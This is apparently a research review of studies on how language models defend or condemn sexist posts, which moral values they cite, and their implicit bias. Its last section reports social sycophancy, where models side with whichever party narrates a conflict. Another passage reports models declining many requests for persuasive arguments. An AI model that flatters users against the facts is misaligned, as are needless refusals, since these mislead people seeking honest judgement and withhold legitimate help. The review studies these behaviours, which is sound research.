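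It is unclear why only GPT-3.5 switched. A bias against defences in GPT-4's judgements can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 judged all eight models. Skill at recognising sexism doesn't explain it either, since Mistral and Zephyr had recognised it better. OpenAI's safety training could have made GPT-3.5's defences of offensive posts evasive, but Meta also trained the chat version of LLaMA-2 heavily for safety. Perhaps GPT-3.5's arguments depended more on each post's content, while weaker models filled the sentence with stock phrases that fitted any post about equally well. Comparing the models' arguments would help to decide this.

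### Is it easier to accuse than to defend?

One exception among eight models is weak evidence on its own, but an earlier experiment on hate speech also suggests that accusation does not always have the advantage. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) took 100 tweets, half of which most labellers had considered hateful, and had GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-3.5, explain both why each tweet was hateful and why it was not. They recruited 2,400 people in the United States to rate the tweets for hatefulness and the explanations for fluency, informativeness, soundness and persuasiveness, all from 1 to 5.

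One tweet suggested banning the Nazis before worrying about the author's own tweets. GPT-3 generated an explanation that this was hateful because it played down the severity of Nazi ideology. Readers rated it 2 out of 5 for persuasiveness. They gave a 4 to the opposite explanation, that the author was only suggesting a better priority.

This tweet was not typical. On average, the accusation was more persuasive than the defence, even for tweets that most labellers had found harmless. Wang and colleagues think this is because the tweets came from a collection made for studying hate speech, and some of the "non-hateful" ones contained slurs. The non-sexist posts in Guo and colleagues' control may have the same problem.

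Wang and colleagues also tried requiring GPT-3's answer to begin with "Let's think step-by-step", which changed the results considerably. The table shows Wang and colleagues' persuasiveness scores beside GPT-3.5's relevance scores on the sexist and non-sexist posts. The two scales differ, so only the gaps within a row are comparable.

| Model and measure | Criticism, sexist or hateful posts | Defence, sexist or hateful posts | Criticism, other posts | Defence, other posts |
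|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, relevance | 88.9 | 74.3 | 84.7 | 87.5 |
| GPT-3, persuasiveness (1 to 5), direct question | 3.60 | 2.33 | 3.37 | 3.03 |
| GPT-3, persuasiveness (1 to 5), step by step | 3.38 | 2.79 | 3.27 | 3.21 |

The step-by-step request cut the accusation's lead from 0.34 to 0.06 on the harmless tweets and from 1.27 to 0.59 on the hateful ones. The defences improved in both cases, while the accusations got slightly worse, perhaps because readers of a plainly offensive tweet prefer a short explanation of what is wrong with it.

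So the advantage of accusation depends on the wording of the request as well as the model, and "inherently" is too strong a word. Guo and colleagues' format may also have exaggerated the advantage. A model criticising a post can often just point to an offensive word, but a model defending it has to offer another reading and support it, which is difficult in one sentence.

### Convincingness

Guo and colleagues asked for persuasive arguments but did not measure whether the arguments were good or whether they persuaded anyone. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of how models argue about moral dilemmas, uses an AI judge whose instructions include a test of argument quality. The judge must consider whether an argument's premises are worthy of belief, whether they are relevant to the conclusion, and whether together they give it enough support.

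In an invented example of the prescribed form, a model might defend the sacred-duty remark by writing that it is not sexist because it aligns with Loyalty and Purity, honouring the devotion of mothers to their families. This defence would do well on all three of Guo and colleagues' questions, because it is clear, it is about the remark, and it helps a reader see what a supporter might value. Many people would also accept its premise that the devotion of mothers deserves honour. But the defence would fail the test of sufficient support, because one can honour mothers without telling all women to become mothers, so the premise gives almost no support to the conclusion.

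A bad argument can still persuade, so neither judging the logic of the defences nor asking readers how persuasive they find them is enough to show how convincing they are. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the hateful tweets without any explanation rated their hatefulness at 3.96 on average. People who also read GPT-3's direct defence gave a statistically significantly lower rating of 3.57, although they rated that defence only 2.33 for persuasiveness. The step-by-step defence scored higher for persuasiveness, at 2.79, but people who read it rated the tweets at 3.81, which was not significantly different from the rating without an explanation. If anything, the defence that people found less persuasive lowered the hatefulness ratings more.

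When people read the accusation and the defence together, the average rating was almost the same as when they read neither. Guo and colleagues' raters judged criticisms and defences of the same posts and already knew what the project was about, so they were probably harder to persuade than someone who comes across a single defence online.

### Tests of newer models

Guo and colleagues used only models from 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Research applying newer models to sexism has mostly had other aims. The roles in Alajmi and Pergola's detection system argue with one another and can change their verdicts, but only to reach the right label. *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026) evaluates models' explanations for sexist and non-sexist videos by comparing them with ones people wrote. A replication of Guo and colleagues' study could likewise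 compare a model's defence of a post with what a supporter of the post would write unaided, to show whether the model's is any better.

The closest test of recent models concerns policy. Amayuelas and colleagues had each of 11 models in use in early 2026 write for and against positions on 14 topics, in 16 languages. One topic was gender equality, where the models might be asked for a news article that focuses on the workplace and opposes gender policies. Guo and colleagues also had each model write both sides, but Amayuelas and colleagues asked for neutral texts as well and let the models choose their opening words.

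The models nearly always complied. Amayuelas and colleagues confirmed 790 refusals in about 74,000 texts, or roughly 1%. The models declined requests to argue against a position more often, a little over 2% of the time. This low rate doesn't hold for every model or every way of asking. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), for example, GPT-5 declined 77% of requests for convincing arguments, while the older GPT-4.1 declined none.

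The two sides were less equal in quality. For each topic, an AI judge read samples of the arguments for and against, and decided whether the model had helped one side more. It graded 85.5% of pairs as even-handed, but only 60% to 75% on gender, immigration and climate change, the three worst topics. When it found an imbalance, it was over 11 times as likely to find that the model had helped the supporting side more. The opposing texts also contained more caveats and counterarguments. Refusals do not explain the pattern, because it also appeared in models that almost never refused.

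*Clash of Languages* thus finds in all 11 models the same kind of gap that GPT-3.5 showed on sexist posts. The two results are only partly comparable, because someone can oppose a quota for women on company boards without holding any sexist belief, and "gender policies" is so vague that two models may have opposed different things. Reasonable people also disagree about quotas, so a fair-minded writer should be able to argue either side. This makes a weak case against a policy easier to blame on the model than a weak defence of a sexist post, which may be weak because there is little to be said for the post.

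*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) is somewhat closer to Guo and colleagues' topic. Its model had to argue, in spoken conversation, that feminism has either gone too far or not gone far enough. When arguing that feminism has gone too far, the model tended to hedge and change the subject.

The size of the gap varies widely between models, though all of them do worst on the same topics. In *Clash of Languages*, the judge called 69% of the pairs from Cohere's Aya Expanse even-handed, against 99% for Mistral Large and nearly 100% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash was also the judge, but the comparison with other judges had shown that it did not favour its own texts. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports a similar range for larger models on paired political requests, from 53% for xAI's Grok 4.3 to about 90% for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.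 In the same study, training a model to treat such pairs consistently raised its even-handed rate from 82% to 98% and ended its refusals on the test. Developers can therefore remove most of the gap on political questions. It is unknown whether the same training would make a model better at defending sexist posts, and many developers would not want it to.

A replication should also go beyond English, the only language in EDOS. Amayuelas and colleagues placed each model's neutral texts on a scale between its own arguments for and against, and found that their position depended more on the language of the request than on the model. Gender was one of the two topics on which language mattered most. Relative to the average for that topic, the neutral texts leaned towards the supporting side in Russian and German, and towards the opposing side in Hindi and Thai. Part of this difference may come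 from the translations, since the requests were translated only once into each language. Still, a model that defends a sexist post half-heartedly in English may well defend it differently in Hindi.

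## Which moral values the arguments appeal to

Every prompt in the main experiment listed the six moral foundations and asked for an argument based on them. Guo and colleagues searched the arguments for keywords to identify which foundations the models cited, then calculated the percentage of each model's criticisms and of its defences that mentioned each foundation.

A keyword search finds the values easily here because the required opening makes a model start by naming them. But the search can't show whether the argument relies on those values. It counts "aligns with loyalty" the same way whether the rest of the sentence explains who is loyal to whom or changes the subject. "Care" is also an everyday word, so the search could count a complaint that nobody cares what men think as an appeal to Care.

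The counts also understate the range of values a model could cite. For five of the eight models, Guo and colleagues used the most probable wording or something very close to it. If such a model assigned a slightly higher probability to Loyalty than to Authority for every post, all its defences could cite Loyalty without ever mentioning Authority.

### Condemning through Care, defending through Loyalty

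GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and Zephyr condemned the posts mostly by appealing to Care and Equality, arguing that the posts harm women or deny them the opportunities men have. The models defended the same posts mostly by appealing to Proportionality, Loyalty and Authority. In one defence, GPT-3.5 cited Loyalty and Authority on the grounds that the speaker wanted to protect a woman and "assert dominance within a consensual relationship".

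Guo and colleagues link this to a known difference between progressive and traditional Americans, but the match is loose. In the research they rely on, which Kirgis (2025) summarises in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, liberals rate care and fairness well above the other foundations, while conservatives rate all of them about equally. A typical conservative defence of the sacred-duty remark would therefore appeal to the welfare of children as well as loyalty to the family. A model that drops Care when it switches to defending the remark gives a one-sided picture of conservatives.

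Mistral appealed to Authority to criticise some posts for overriding a woman's authority over her own life, and to defend others because the man was asserting his right to decide about his own money. Guo and colleagues point out that Authority in the theory means deference to established leaders, so neither use is correct. Mistral's arguments are about freedom from other people's control, which some versions of the theory, including the one Kirgis used, treat as a separate foundation called Liberty. The prompt did not offer Liberty as an option, so Mistral may have made a sensible point under the wrong label.

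Falcon cited Care far too often in its arguments for both sides. Guo and colleagues suspect this is because the word is common in training text, and they found that "care" and "caring" were the most frequent moral terms in two datasets used to fine-tune Zephyr. But Zephyr did not overuse Care, so frequency alone can't be the cause. Care also came first in the prompt's list, and a weak model may just have picked the first item. Shuffling the list would test this.

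### Differences between kinds of post

Five models (GPT-3.5, Mistral, LLaMA-2, Vicuna and Zephyr) cited different values for different kinds of sexism. Falcon, WizardLM and GPT4ALL-j, the three worst at detecting sexism, repeated much the same arguments throughout. Varying the arguments only partly explains why GPT-3.5 alone lost its advantage in criticism on the non-sexist posts, since the other four models that varied theirs kept that advantage.

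GPT-3.5 condemned casual slurs by appealing to Care and Equality, and defended them with a mixture of values, arguing that the speaker had not used the word in a sexist way. It condemned support for mistreatment or discrimination mainly by appealing to Equality. It defended mistreatment by appealing to Proportionality, presenting the treatment as a fair result of what people had done or of who they were. Applying Proportionality to who people are misuses the value, because being a woman is neither a merit nor a contribution.

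Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Zephyr sometimes appealed to Equality to defend mistreatment, arguing that mistreating one group might make things fairer for another. In one post, the speaker complains that women, at 51% of the population, are allowed to hate the other 49%. LLaMA-2 missed the sarcasm and answered that the post acknowledges the equal right of both sexes to express their opinions, when the speaker is complaining that the right is unequal. Equality was still a reasonable value to name, since the speaker apparently believes that men have to follow a stricter rule. People on both sides of an argument about sexism can appeal to Equality if they disagree about who is worse off.

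### Three defences examined

One commenter tells another man that "women are accessories" and that he shouldn't get too invested. LLaMA-2 claimed that this aligns with Care and Equality because it recognises women's "value and worth as human beings". But calling women accessories treats them as replaceable objects, which denies that worth. Nothing in the post supports either value, but a keyword search still records a defence based on Care and Equality because LLaMA-2 names them.

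A better defence would have appealed to Care for the man, since the commenter seems to be warning a friend not to get hurt. The remark would still be sexist, because one can console a friend without comparing women to handbags, but this defence would give readers some idea of why men say such things to each other.

Another post claims that black women get more replies on the dating app Tinder than white men, and that this "female privilege" cancels out their disadvantage as black people. GPT-3.5 cited Proportionality and Equality, arguing that people should be treated fairly and that privilege can exist in different groups. These values are somewhat relevant, since the post weighs one group's advantages against its disadvantages. But replies on a dating app don't help a woman who loses a job because she is black. The defence works only if the two are comparable, and GPT-3.5 gave no reason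 to think they are. Equality supports the general principle that everyone's advantages count, but not the post's claim that this advantage cancels out the disadvantage.

In the third case, the value fits the post well but has no bearing on the charge of sexism. The speaker laments that England has sunk from a great empire to the "bitch" of Islam. GPT-3.5's defence appeals to Loyalty and Authority, citing the speaker's concern for England's cultural identity. Loyalty to the nation probably does motivate the speaker, but the charge concerns the use of a word for a woman to mean something degraded and servile, and a patriot can use the word that way too. The defence also replaces one prejudice with another by offering hostility to Muslims as the innocent explanation.

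Counting the cited values does not distinguish between these three defences. The third is the most useful for understanding the speakers, although it fails completely as a denial of sexism.

### The values of people who hold sexist views

If the models' defences reflect real moral outlooks, people who score high for sexism should care more about the values that the models cite. Precopio and Ramsey (2017) studied how moral concerns relate to feminism among men in *Dude Looks Like a Feminist!*. The figures are in Precopio's 2015 thesis of the same title, which surveyed 124 men in the United States using the older five-foundation questionnaire, where fairness is a single value. Setiajaya and Aditya studied hostile sexism among 231 young Chinese Indonesians in *Kontribusi Fondasi Moral terhadap Tingkat Seksisme Bermusuhan Masyarakat Beretnis Tionghoa di Jakarta* (2025). They used the newer questionnaire,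 which has the same six foundations that Guo and colleagues used.

The table shows how strongly each foundation correlated with sexism, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A negative figure means people who valued the foundation more tended to be less sexist.

| Foundation | US men, benevolent sexism | US men, hostile sexism | Jakarta men, hostile sexism | Jakarta women, hostile sexism |
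|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.05 | −0.14 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Fairness (undivided) | −0.06 | −0.20 | – | – |
| Equality | – | – | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Proportionality | – | – | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Loyalty | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Authority | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Purity | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

Loyalty and Authority are associated with sexism in all four columns, which supports the models' use of those two values. When Precopio held political views and the other foundations constant, Loyalty and Authority predicted benevolent sexism, while Purity predicted hostile sexism. The evidence for this division is weak, because the sample was small, the three foundations were closely related, and their simple correlations with the two kinds of sexism barely differ.

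*Relationships between Ambivalent Sexism and the Five Moral Foundations in Domestic Violence* (Vecina and Piñuela, 2017) studied men convicted of violence against a partner. It controlled for political orientation and found that benevolent sexism was associated with greater concern for authority, and hostile sexism with less concern for fairness. Jung and colleagues found both correlations in the questionnaire answers of 17 language models, though such answers are weak evidence of how a model behaves. Among the men, only concern for fairness predicted whether they intended to change. This suggests that hostile sexism may owe as much to a lack of concern for fairness as to any value the person holds. A model that must name the values a post "aligns with" cannot report that a value is missing.

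The models match people less well on the other values. They regularly appeal to Proportionality in their defences, but there is little evidence that it is a source of sexism. Only Setiajaya and Aditya measured it separately, and its effect fell to almost nothing once they held the other foundations constant. Among the American men, Purity correlates with sexism about as strongly as Loyalty does, but it isn't part of the models' main pattern. This is surprising because, as *Ambivalent Sexism and Religion* shows, the standard questionnaire on sexism includes the statement that many women have "a quality of purity" few men possess. The choice of posts may explain the difference, since a crude comment from Gab or Reddit is hard to present as an expression of Purity.

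All these studies measure the values that people hold, which may differ from the reasons they would give for a particular remark. A correlation also doesn't prove that loyalty makes anyone sexist. Vecina Jiménez, Chacón Gómez and Piñuela Sánchez, in *The mediating role of moral absolutism*, found that moral absolutism, the belief that one's own morality is objectively correct, mediates the link between sexist attitudes and Loyalty, Authority and Purity. If so, a sexist who cites Loyalty may differ from other loyal people mainly in how certain he is, which counting the values in his argument would not reveal.

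### What newer models favour

Kirgis had 21 models, the latest from early 2025, rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenarios. In one, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. Compared with a representative sample of Americans, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity (another name for Purity) more leniently. The gap was widest for loyalty, and it grew as models became more capable for almost every developer.

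Models defend sexism by citing the values that most models, in their own judgments, take less seriously than the public does. The defences therefore probably don't express a model's own leanings, at least for models like those Kirgis tested. It seems more likely that a model cites whatever values it associates with the side it has to argue. However, nobody seems to have counted the values in newer models' defences of sexism, and rating an office joke is a very different task from writing such a defence.

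*MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) addresses the separate question of how well models can identify the morality in somebody else's words. It contains 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese, about half of them hate speech. Native speakers labelled each tweet with up to three moral categories and highlighted the words that conveyed them. Upholding a value and violating it are separate categories, so a tweet about cruelty counts as Harm and one about kindness as Care.

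Trager and colleagues then gave the tweets to Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini. Across various prompts, the models' F1 scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.84 for detecting hate speech, but from 0.18 to 0.44 for naming the moral categories, with scores above 0.35 only on the Italian tweets. The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if it matched any of the human labels. A model can therefore recognise that a post is hateful and still misidentify the moral concern behind it. This is a reason to distrust the values that Guo and colleagues' weaker models attached to posts.

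The models may be better than their low scores suggest. Two people labelled the Portuguese tweets and agreed well after discussing their differences. The other three languages had one labeller each, so a "wrong" answer in those languages is one that differs from a single person's label. Neither model is recent, and 2026 models may well do better.

According to the human labels, hateful tweets rarely lacked moral content. Most accused their targets of violating a value, especially through Harm, Degradation or Betrayal, while some appealed to Loyalty or Fairness to justify hostility towards another group. If implicit sexism works in a similar way, many posters would explain themselves by saying what women have done wrong. When Guo and colleagues prompted for defences, they asked which values the post honours. This turned an accusation into a statement of principle, so the defence will often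 sound nobler than the person who wrote the post.

### Objections to Moral Foundations Theory

Guo and colleagues acknowledge several criticisms of the theory behind their six values, including that it doesn't fit all populations equally well. The values are hard to measure consistently across countries, and their relationship with conservatism varies between racial and cultural groups.

In the Jakarta results, both women and men who endorsed Equality more strongly tended to show more hostile sexism, even though the models used Equality to condemn sexism. One likely cause is the wording of the questionnaire. Its example Equality item is that the world would be better if everyone had the same income, and someone can believe that while also believing that women exaggerate their problems at work. Setiajaya and Aditya suggest instead that equality can feel like a threat to the existing order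 and provoke a defensive reaction, but this is less likely because it would explain hostility among people who dislike equality, and these participants endorsed it. All six foundations, even Care, also correlated positively with sexism, which suggests that some participants tended to agree with whatever they read. Whether the cause is the wording or this tendency to agree, it is unsafe to assume that a person who values Equality will object to sexism.

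Another criticism is that all moral judgement comes down to perceived harm. On this view, someone who says that a working mother betrays her family believes that her children suffer, and "loyalty" is another word for avoiding that harm. The models use different moral terms for the two sides, but the sides would then disagree only about who gets hurt. It would also be more reasonable for Falcon to cite Care for both sides, provided its output specified who was being harmed.

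In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) found evidence against the harm view in the internal activity of 14 models, meaning the numbers a model computes while processing a text. They recorded this activity as the models read scenarios about each moral foundation. For loyalty, for example, they subtracted the average activity for the other scenarios from the average for the loyalty scenarios, which gave a "direction" for loyalty. The directions for different foundations were clearly distinct, and they separated Reddit posts that people had labelled with different foundations. Adding a direction to a model's activity as it processed text shifted its moral judgements in the expected way.

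Yu and colleagues conclude that this result supports the view that morality has several foundations rather than a single dimension of harm. The result does show that models have more than a set of moral catchwords, but it is weaker evidence about human morality. Scenarios about disloyalty differ in subject matter from those about disgusting acts, so a model that has learnt from human writing should be able to tell them apart even if harm explains why people condemn both.

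In reply to the critics, Guo and colleagues claim only that the theory gives a practical, high-level understanding of moral judgement in their setting, and they say that its wider use needs more research. That is enough to justify comparing the vocabulary of two sets of arguments, but not their further suggestion that models mirror social norms, which depends on the six values being the ones people actually reason with.

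### Did the prompt produce the pattern?

The list of six values limited what the models could say, but both prompts included the same list, so it can't explain why criticisms and defences cited different values.

The models may have produced this pattern because the prompts named Moral Foundations Theory. They had probably been trained on a lot of text about the theory, including the well-known claim that liberals stress care and fairness while conservatives also value loyalty, authority and purity. A model asked to defend a sexist post could infer that the defender is a conservative and supply the values that the literature assigns to conservatives. The defences would then reflect what psychologists have written about conservatives, and the agreement with psychological research that Guo and colleagues found would be partly circular.

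Some evidence suggests that the pattern doesn't depend entirely on the prompt. *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems* (2025) measured the moral content of manipulative texts that Llama 3.1 wrote using techniques such as slogans and guilt by association. On average, the texts scored 0.32 for Loyalty, 0.31 for Care and 0.24 for Authority, but less than 0.1 for Fairness and Purity. So a model writing one-sided persuasion may appeal to Loyalty and Authority anyway. But the texts scored almost as high for Care as for Loyalty, and the scores depended partly on the technique. For example, appeals to time, which stress continuity and tradition, scored 0.53 for Loyalty.

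Researchers could easily test whether the models connect Loyalty and Authority with sexism unprompted. They could ask for defences of the same posts without mentioning the theory or any values, then have people who don't know which side each text supports label the moral concerns in it. If Loyalty and Authority still dominated, the models would have made the connection without prompting. A second version could keep the list of values but add Liberty and a few irrelevant ones, such as punctuality. If a model argued that a sexist post aligns with punctuality, that would show that it can cite a value merely because the value is on the list.

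## What models say when asked for a judgement instead of a defence

Guo and colleagues' prompts specified the verdict for the model. Someone who wonders about her boss's remark is more likely to ask a chatbot whether the remark was sexist, which leaves the answer open. GPT-3.5 defended sexist posts when told to, but it seldom answered "not sexist" when researchers asked it an open question.

### Is this sexist, and why?

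For *A Matter of Perspective(s)* (2025), Aoyagui, Stemmler and colleagues collected 101 scenarios of subtle sexism in 2021 by searching Reddit, Twitter and the Everyday Sexism website for phrases such as "why is this sexist?" They gave 104 people in the United States five or six scenarios each and asked whether each one was sexist and why. They also gave every scenario three times to GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

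The researchers discarded answers that made no sense or gave no reason. This removed 209 of the 516 human answers and 74 of GPT-3's 303, but none from the three later models. The human figures therefore describe people who were willing to explain themselves. They then classified each remaining answer by its verdict and by whose point of view it considered, which could be several people's or nobody's.

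| | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verdict** | | | | | |
| Sexist | 53% | 36% | 52% | 56% | 63% |
| Not sexist | 38% | 49% | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| It depends | 6% | 11% | 32% | 22% | 26% |
| No verdict | 3% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 2% |
| **Point of view considered** | | | | | |
| Harm to the victim | 15% | 26% | 84% | 82% | 95% |
| Intentions of the accused | 28% | 35% | 34% | 43% | 41% |
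| The answerer's own views or experience | 14% | 38% | 11% | 2% | 4% |

The three later models called scenarios sexist about as often as people did, or somewhat more often. When they didn't call a scenario sexist, people mostly answered no, while the models often answered that it depends. Guo and colleagues' detection test allowed only a yes or a no. With a third option, GPT-3.5 might have answered "it depends" for some of the sexist comments it missed there.

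The value of such an answer depends on the condition it sets, and the models' conditions usually concerned what the speaker meant. Llama 3.1, for example, wrote that chivalry can be a good trait if it comes from a "genuine desire to show respect and kindness". This is a poor test on Glick and Fiske's account, because a benevolent sexist does feel respect and kindness towards women. A better test is whether the man would do the same for another man. For the word "hysterical", GPT-4 gave a more useful condition, which a reader can check against the conversation without guessing at anyone's motives. It explained that doctors once attributed hysteria to the womb, and concluded that the word is sexist when someone uses it to belittle a woman's emotions.

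The later models considered harm to the victim in 82% to 95% of their answers, against 15% for people. This includes answers that looked for harm and found none. Length explains part of the gap, because a model that writes a paragraph has more room for other people's points of view than someone typing a line into a survey. But longer answers should also have mentioned the intentions of the accused much more often, and the later models did so in only 34% to 43% of answers, against 28% for people. The later models' training probably also steers them towards considering harm.

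This partly answers the question of whether Guo and colleagues' list of six values produced the pattern they found. Aoyagui and colleagues gave the models no list, and harm, which is close to Care, still came up in the answers. The study can't show whether the answers would also appeal to Loyalty and Authority without a list, because the later models so rarely defended a scenario.

The human answers show how people defend such remarks in their own words. Of the 116 answers that found no sexism, 45 mentioned the intentions of the accused, more than mentioned any other point of view. Some said the speaker was joking, others that he was rude to everyone, and one wrote "hell no because it's true". Another called a scenario "Traditional, not necessarily sexist", which comes close to an appeal to Authority. But most of the examples are denials based on fact, humour or good intentions, and sound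 little like the moral arguments that GPT-3.5 wrote for Guo and colleagues. The respondents were ordinary people, so those who post on Gab may argue differently.

GPT-3 gave the most "not sexist" answers and often wrote as if it were a person. It began one answer by claiming to be a mother of three daughters and a feminist. OpenAI had not yet trained GPT-3 as a chat assistant, so it continued the text much as somebody on a web forum might. Its verdicts are best read as samples of what people write online. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used "I" mainly to state that an AI has no opinions, and then usually gave a verdict anyway.

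Models also often change their answer when asked again. The three later models gave the same verdict all three times for only 55% to 58% of the scenarios. None of the four models is current, and a 2026 model may hedge less or more. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many Arabic comments, which suggests that newer models have not returned to GPT-3's pattern of finding nothing wrong.

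### Questionnaires and reference letters

A question about sexism reveals what is being tested, unlike a request for a reference letter. Jung and colleagues found that models' scores on the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory did not predict how stereotyped their letters were.

The questionnaire did look sound when compared with others. As in people, models that scored higher for sexism also tended to score higher for racism, with a correlation of 0.47. The correlations described earlier were 0.43 between authority and benevolent sexism, and −0.37 between fairness and hostile sexism. With only 17 models, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.49 in either direction to be significant on the usual two-sided test, so these figures are suggestive at best.

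For the letters, each model recommended 24 women called Kelly and 24 men called Joseph, who differed only in age and occupation. Jung and colleagues counted words from five lists. Three lists contain words that referees stereotypically use for men, such as "leader", "outstanding" and "talent". The other two contain words typical of letters for women, such as "warm" and "hardworking". For a male list, the score is an odds ratio:

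(m ÷ (M − m)) ÷ (f ÷ (F − f))

Here m is the number of listed words in the men's letters and M is the total number of words in those letters, while f and F are the same counts for the women's letters. For a female list, the ratio is inverted. A score of 1 means no difference, and a higher score means more stereotyped letters. Each model's final score is the average over the five lists.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low for sexism on the questionnaire, but in its letters it praised one woman for her "warm and generous spirit" and used many such words for female candidates.

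The result is harder to interpret because the list of "communal" words, meant to capture warmth, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Suppose a model writes 300-word letters for Kelly and Joseph that are identical except for the names and pronouns. Kelly's letter has "her" 12 times, where Joseph's has "his" eight times and "him" four times, and both contain eight other words from the list. The count is then 20 for Kelly and 12 for Joseph, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.7 even though the letters treat the two candidates alike.

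This flaw inflates every model's score, so a score above 1 doesn't prove that a model's letters are sexist. It matters less for comparing models, but it adds noise, which makes any real correlation harder to find. One model couldn't follow the instructions for the letters, which left only 16 models to compare. The study therefore gives no reason to trust the questionnaire as a guide to behaviour, but it is weak evidence that models with low questionnaire scores behave worse.

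Jung and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that direct questions trigger safeguards that ordinary tasks do not. An item such as "Women are too easily offended" is itself a sexist statement. Developers can easily anticipate it, and a model trained to avoid agreeing with such statements will reject it. A request for a reference letter contains nothing to reject, and the finished letter also looks harmless, since there is nothing wrong with calling a woman warm. The bias appears only when someone compares many letters for women with many for men, so people who rate a model's answers one at a time during training would never see it.

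The answer format may also matter. Jung and colleagues had the models choose a number on a scale and added strict instructions to limit refusals, whereas the letters were free text. Having the models discuss the same statements in free text would help separate the effect of the format from that of the safeguards.

### Implicit bias in the model

Stereotyped letters would be implicit bias in the model, not implicit sexism in a text. A model can be good at recognising implicit sexism and still show implicit bias. It might correctly explain what is wrong with the sacred-duty remark, then advise a mother to turn down a promotion that it would tell a father to accept.

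Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, tested 11 models for implicit bias with short stories about two people. Each story is followed by a question it doesn't answer, so the right answer is "unknown". In one story, two people in a park are trying to remember the details of a gala, and the question is which of them has trouble remembering things. The explicit version describes one man as old and the other as younger, while the implicit version describes Person A as having wrinkles and Person B as having smooth skin. One of the implicit cues for gender is a beard.

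The eight models with downloadable weights correctly answered "unknown" 87% of the time in the explicit version, but only 27% in the implicit one. Their average bias score rose from 0.05 in the explicit version to 0.31 in the implicit one. A model scores 0 if it always answers "unknown" or guesses without favouring the stereotype, and 1 if it always picks the stereotyped answer. The models nearly always answered correctly when the cues were irrelevant, such as owning a blue pen, so the unusual format didn't cause their errors.

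Gender was the least affected of the six characteristics tested, and caste the most. Several models scored near zero on gender, although Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.38. Adding a fairness instruction and five worked examples to the prompt cut the average gender score to 0.01. Researchers have studied gender bias more than any other kind, so developers have probably done more to train against it.

The three commercial models showed much less bias in the implicit version, with scores of 0.03 to 0.10. GPT-5-mini still gave the correct "unknown" only 42% of the time and otherwise guessed without evidence, but its guesses hardly favoured the stereotype.

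"Implicit" has a slightly different meaning here than in the study of letters. In Vedula and colleagues' test, the story conveys a person's group indirectly, though the question can be as direct as who the criminal is. In the letters, the prompt states the candidate's gender openly and the bias is in the choice of words. Both results support the explanation based on safeguards, since the models did worse when the wording made it less obvious that the subject was prejudice.

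### When the user is a party to the dispute

So far the user has had no stake in the answer. But many people who ask about a remark made it themselves, and chatbots are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the case warrants. Sycophancy is hard to measure in moral questions because there is no answer key to show whether a model that sides with the user is being sycophantic or is right.

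Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, dealt with this by asking models to judge the same conflict from each side. They took 1,591 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and readers judge whether they were at fault. Readers had cleared the writer in every one of these posts. GPT-4o then rewrote each story from the other party's point of view. In one pair, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her she knew nothing, and the mother asks whether she was wrong to call her daughter young and stupid. GPT-4o cleared both, while Gemini cleared the daughter and blamed the mother.

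The score is the share of conflicts in which a model clears both parties. It averaged 48% across 11 models and ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model. GPT-5 scored 22%. A model that judged each party by tossing a coin would clear both 25% of the time.

Pairing the stories rules out a simple difference in moral standards between the model and Reddit's readers, but it doesn't prove that the model is deferring to the user. A lenient model might clear nearly everyone, and each narrator tells the story in their own favour. As a remedy, Cheng and colleagues rewrote the stories in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party. The rate changed by at most five percentage points in the three models for which they report it. This suggests that the other explanations matter, because the rate should have changed more if deference were the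 main cause.

Training probably contributes to any deference models show. Cheng and colleagues examined answers to requests for advice in the datasets of human preferences that developers use to train models. They found that 38% of the preferred answers validated the user's feelings, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The difference is small, but a model learns from many thousands of such comparisons.

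Sycophancy also depends on how people access the model. Developers and most researchers use an API, a programming interface, while the public uses an app or website where the company may add its own instructions. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran the paired test both ways on 1,000 conflicts, using four models from spring 2026.

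| Model | Both parties cleared, API | Both parties cleared, consumer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

The rate roughly doubled in the consumer versions of the three American models and halved in DeepSeek's. Klem and Peters think that companies instruct their consumer products to be warm, but their study could not identify the cause. They also suggest that DeepSeek's result may reflect the value Chinese culture places on harmony, but the same Chinese company provides both versions, so its culture can't explain the difference between them. Results from API tests can therefore differ greatly from what ordinary users see. According to a review that Klem and Peters cite, 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy relied mainly on APIs.

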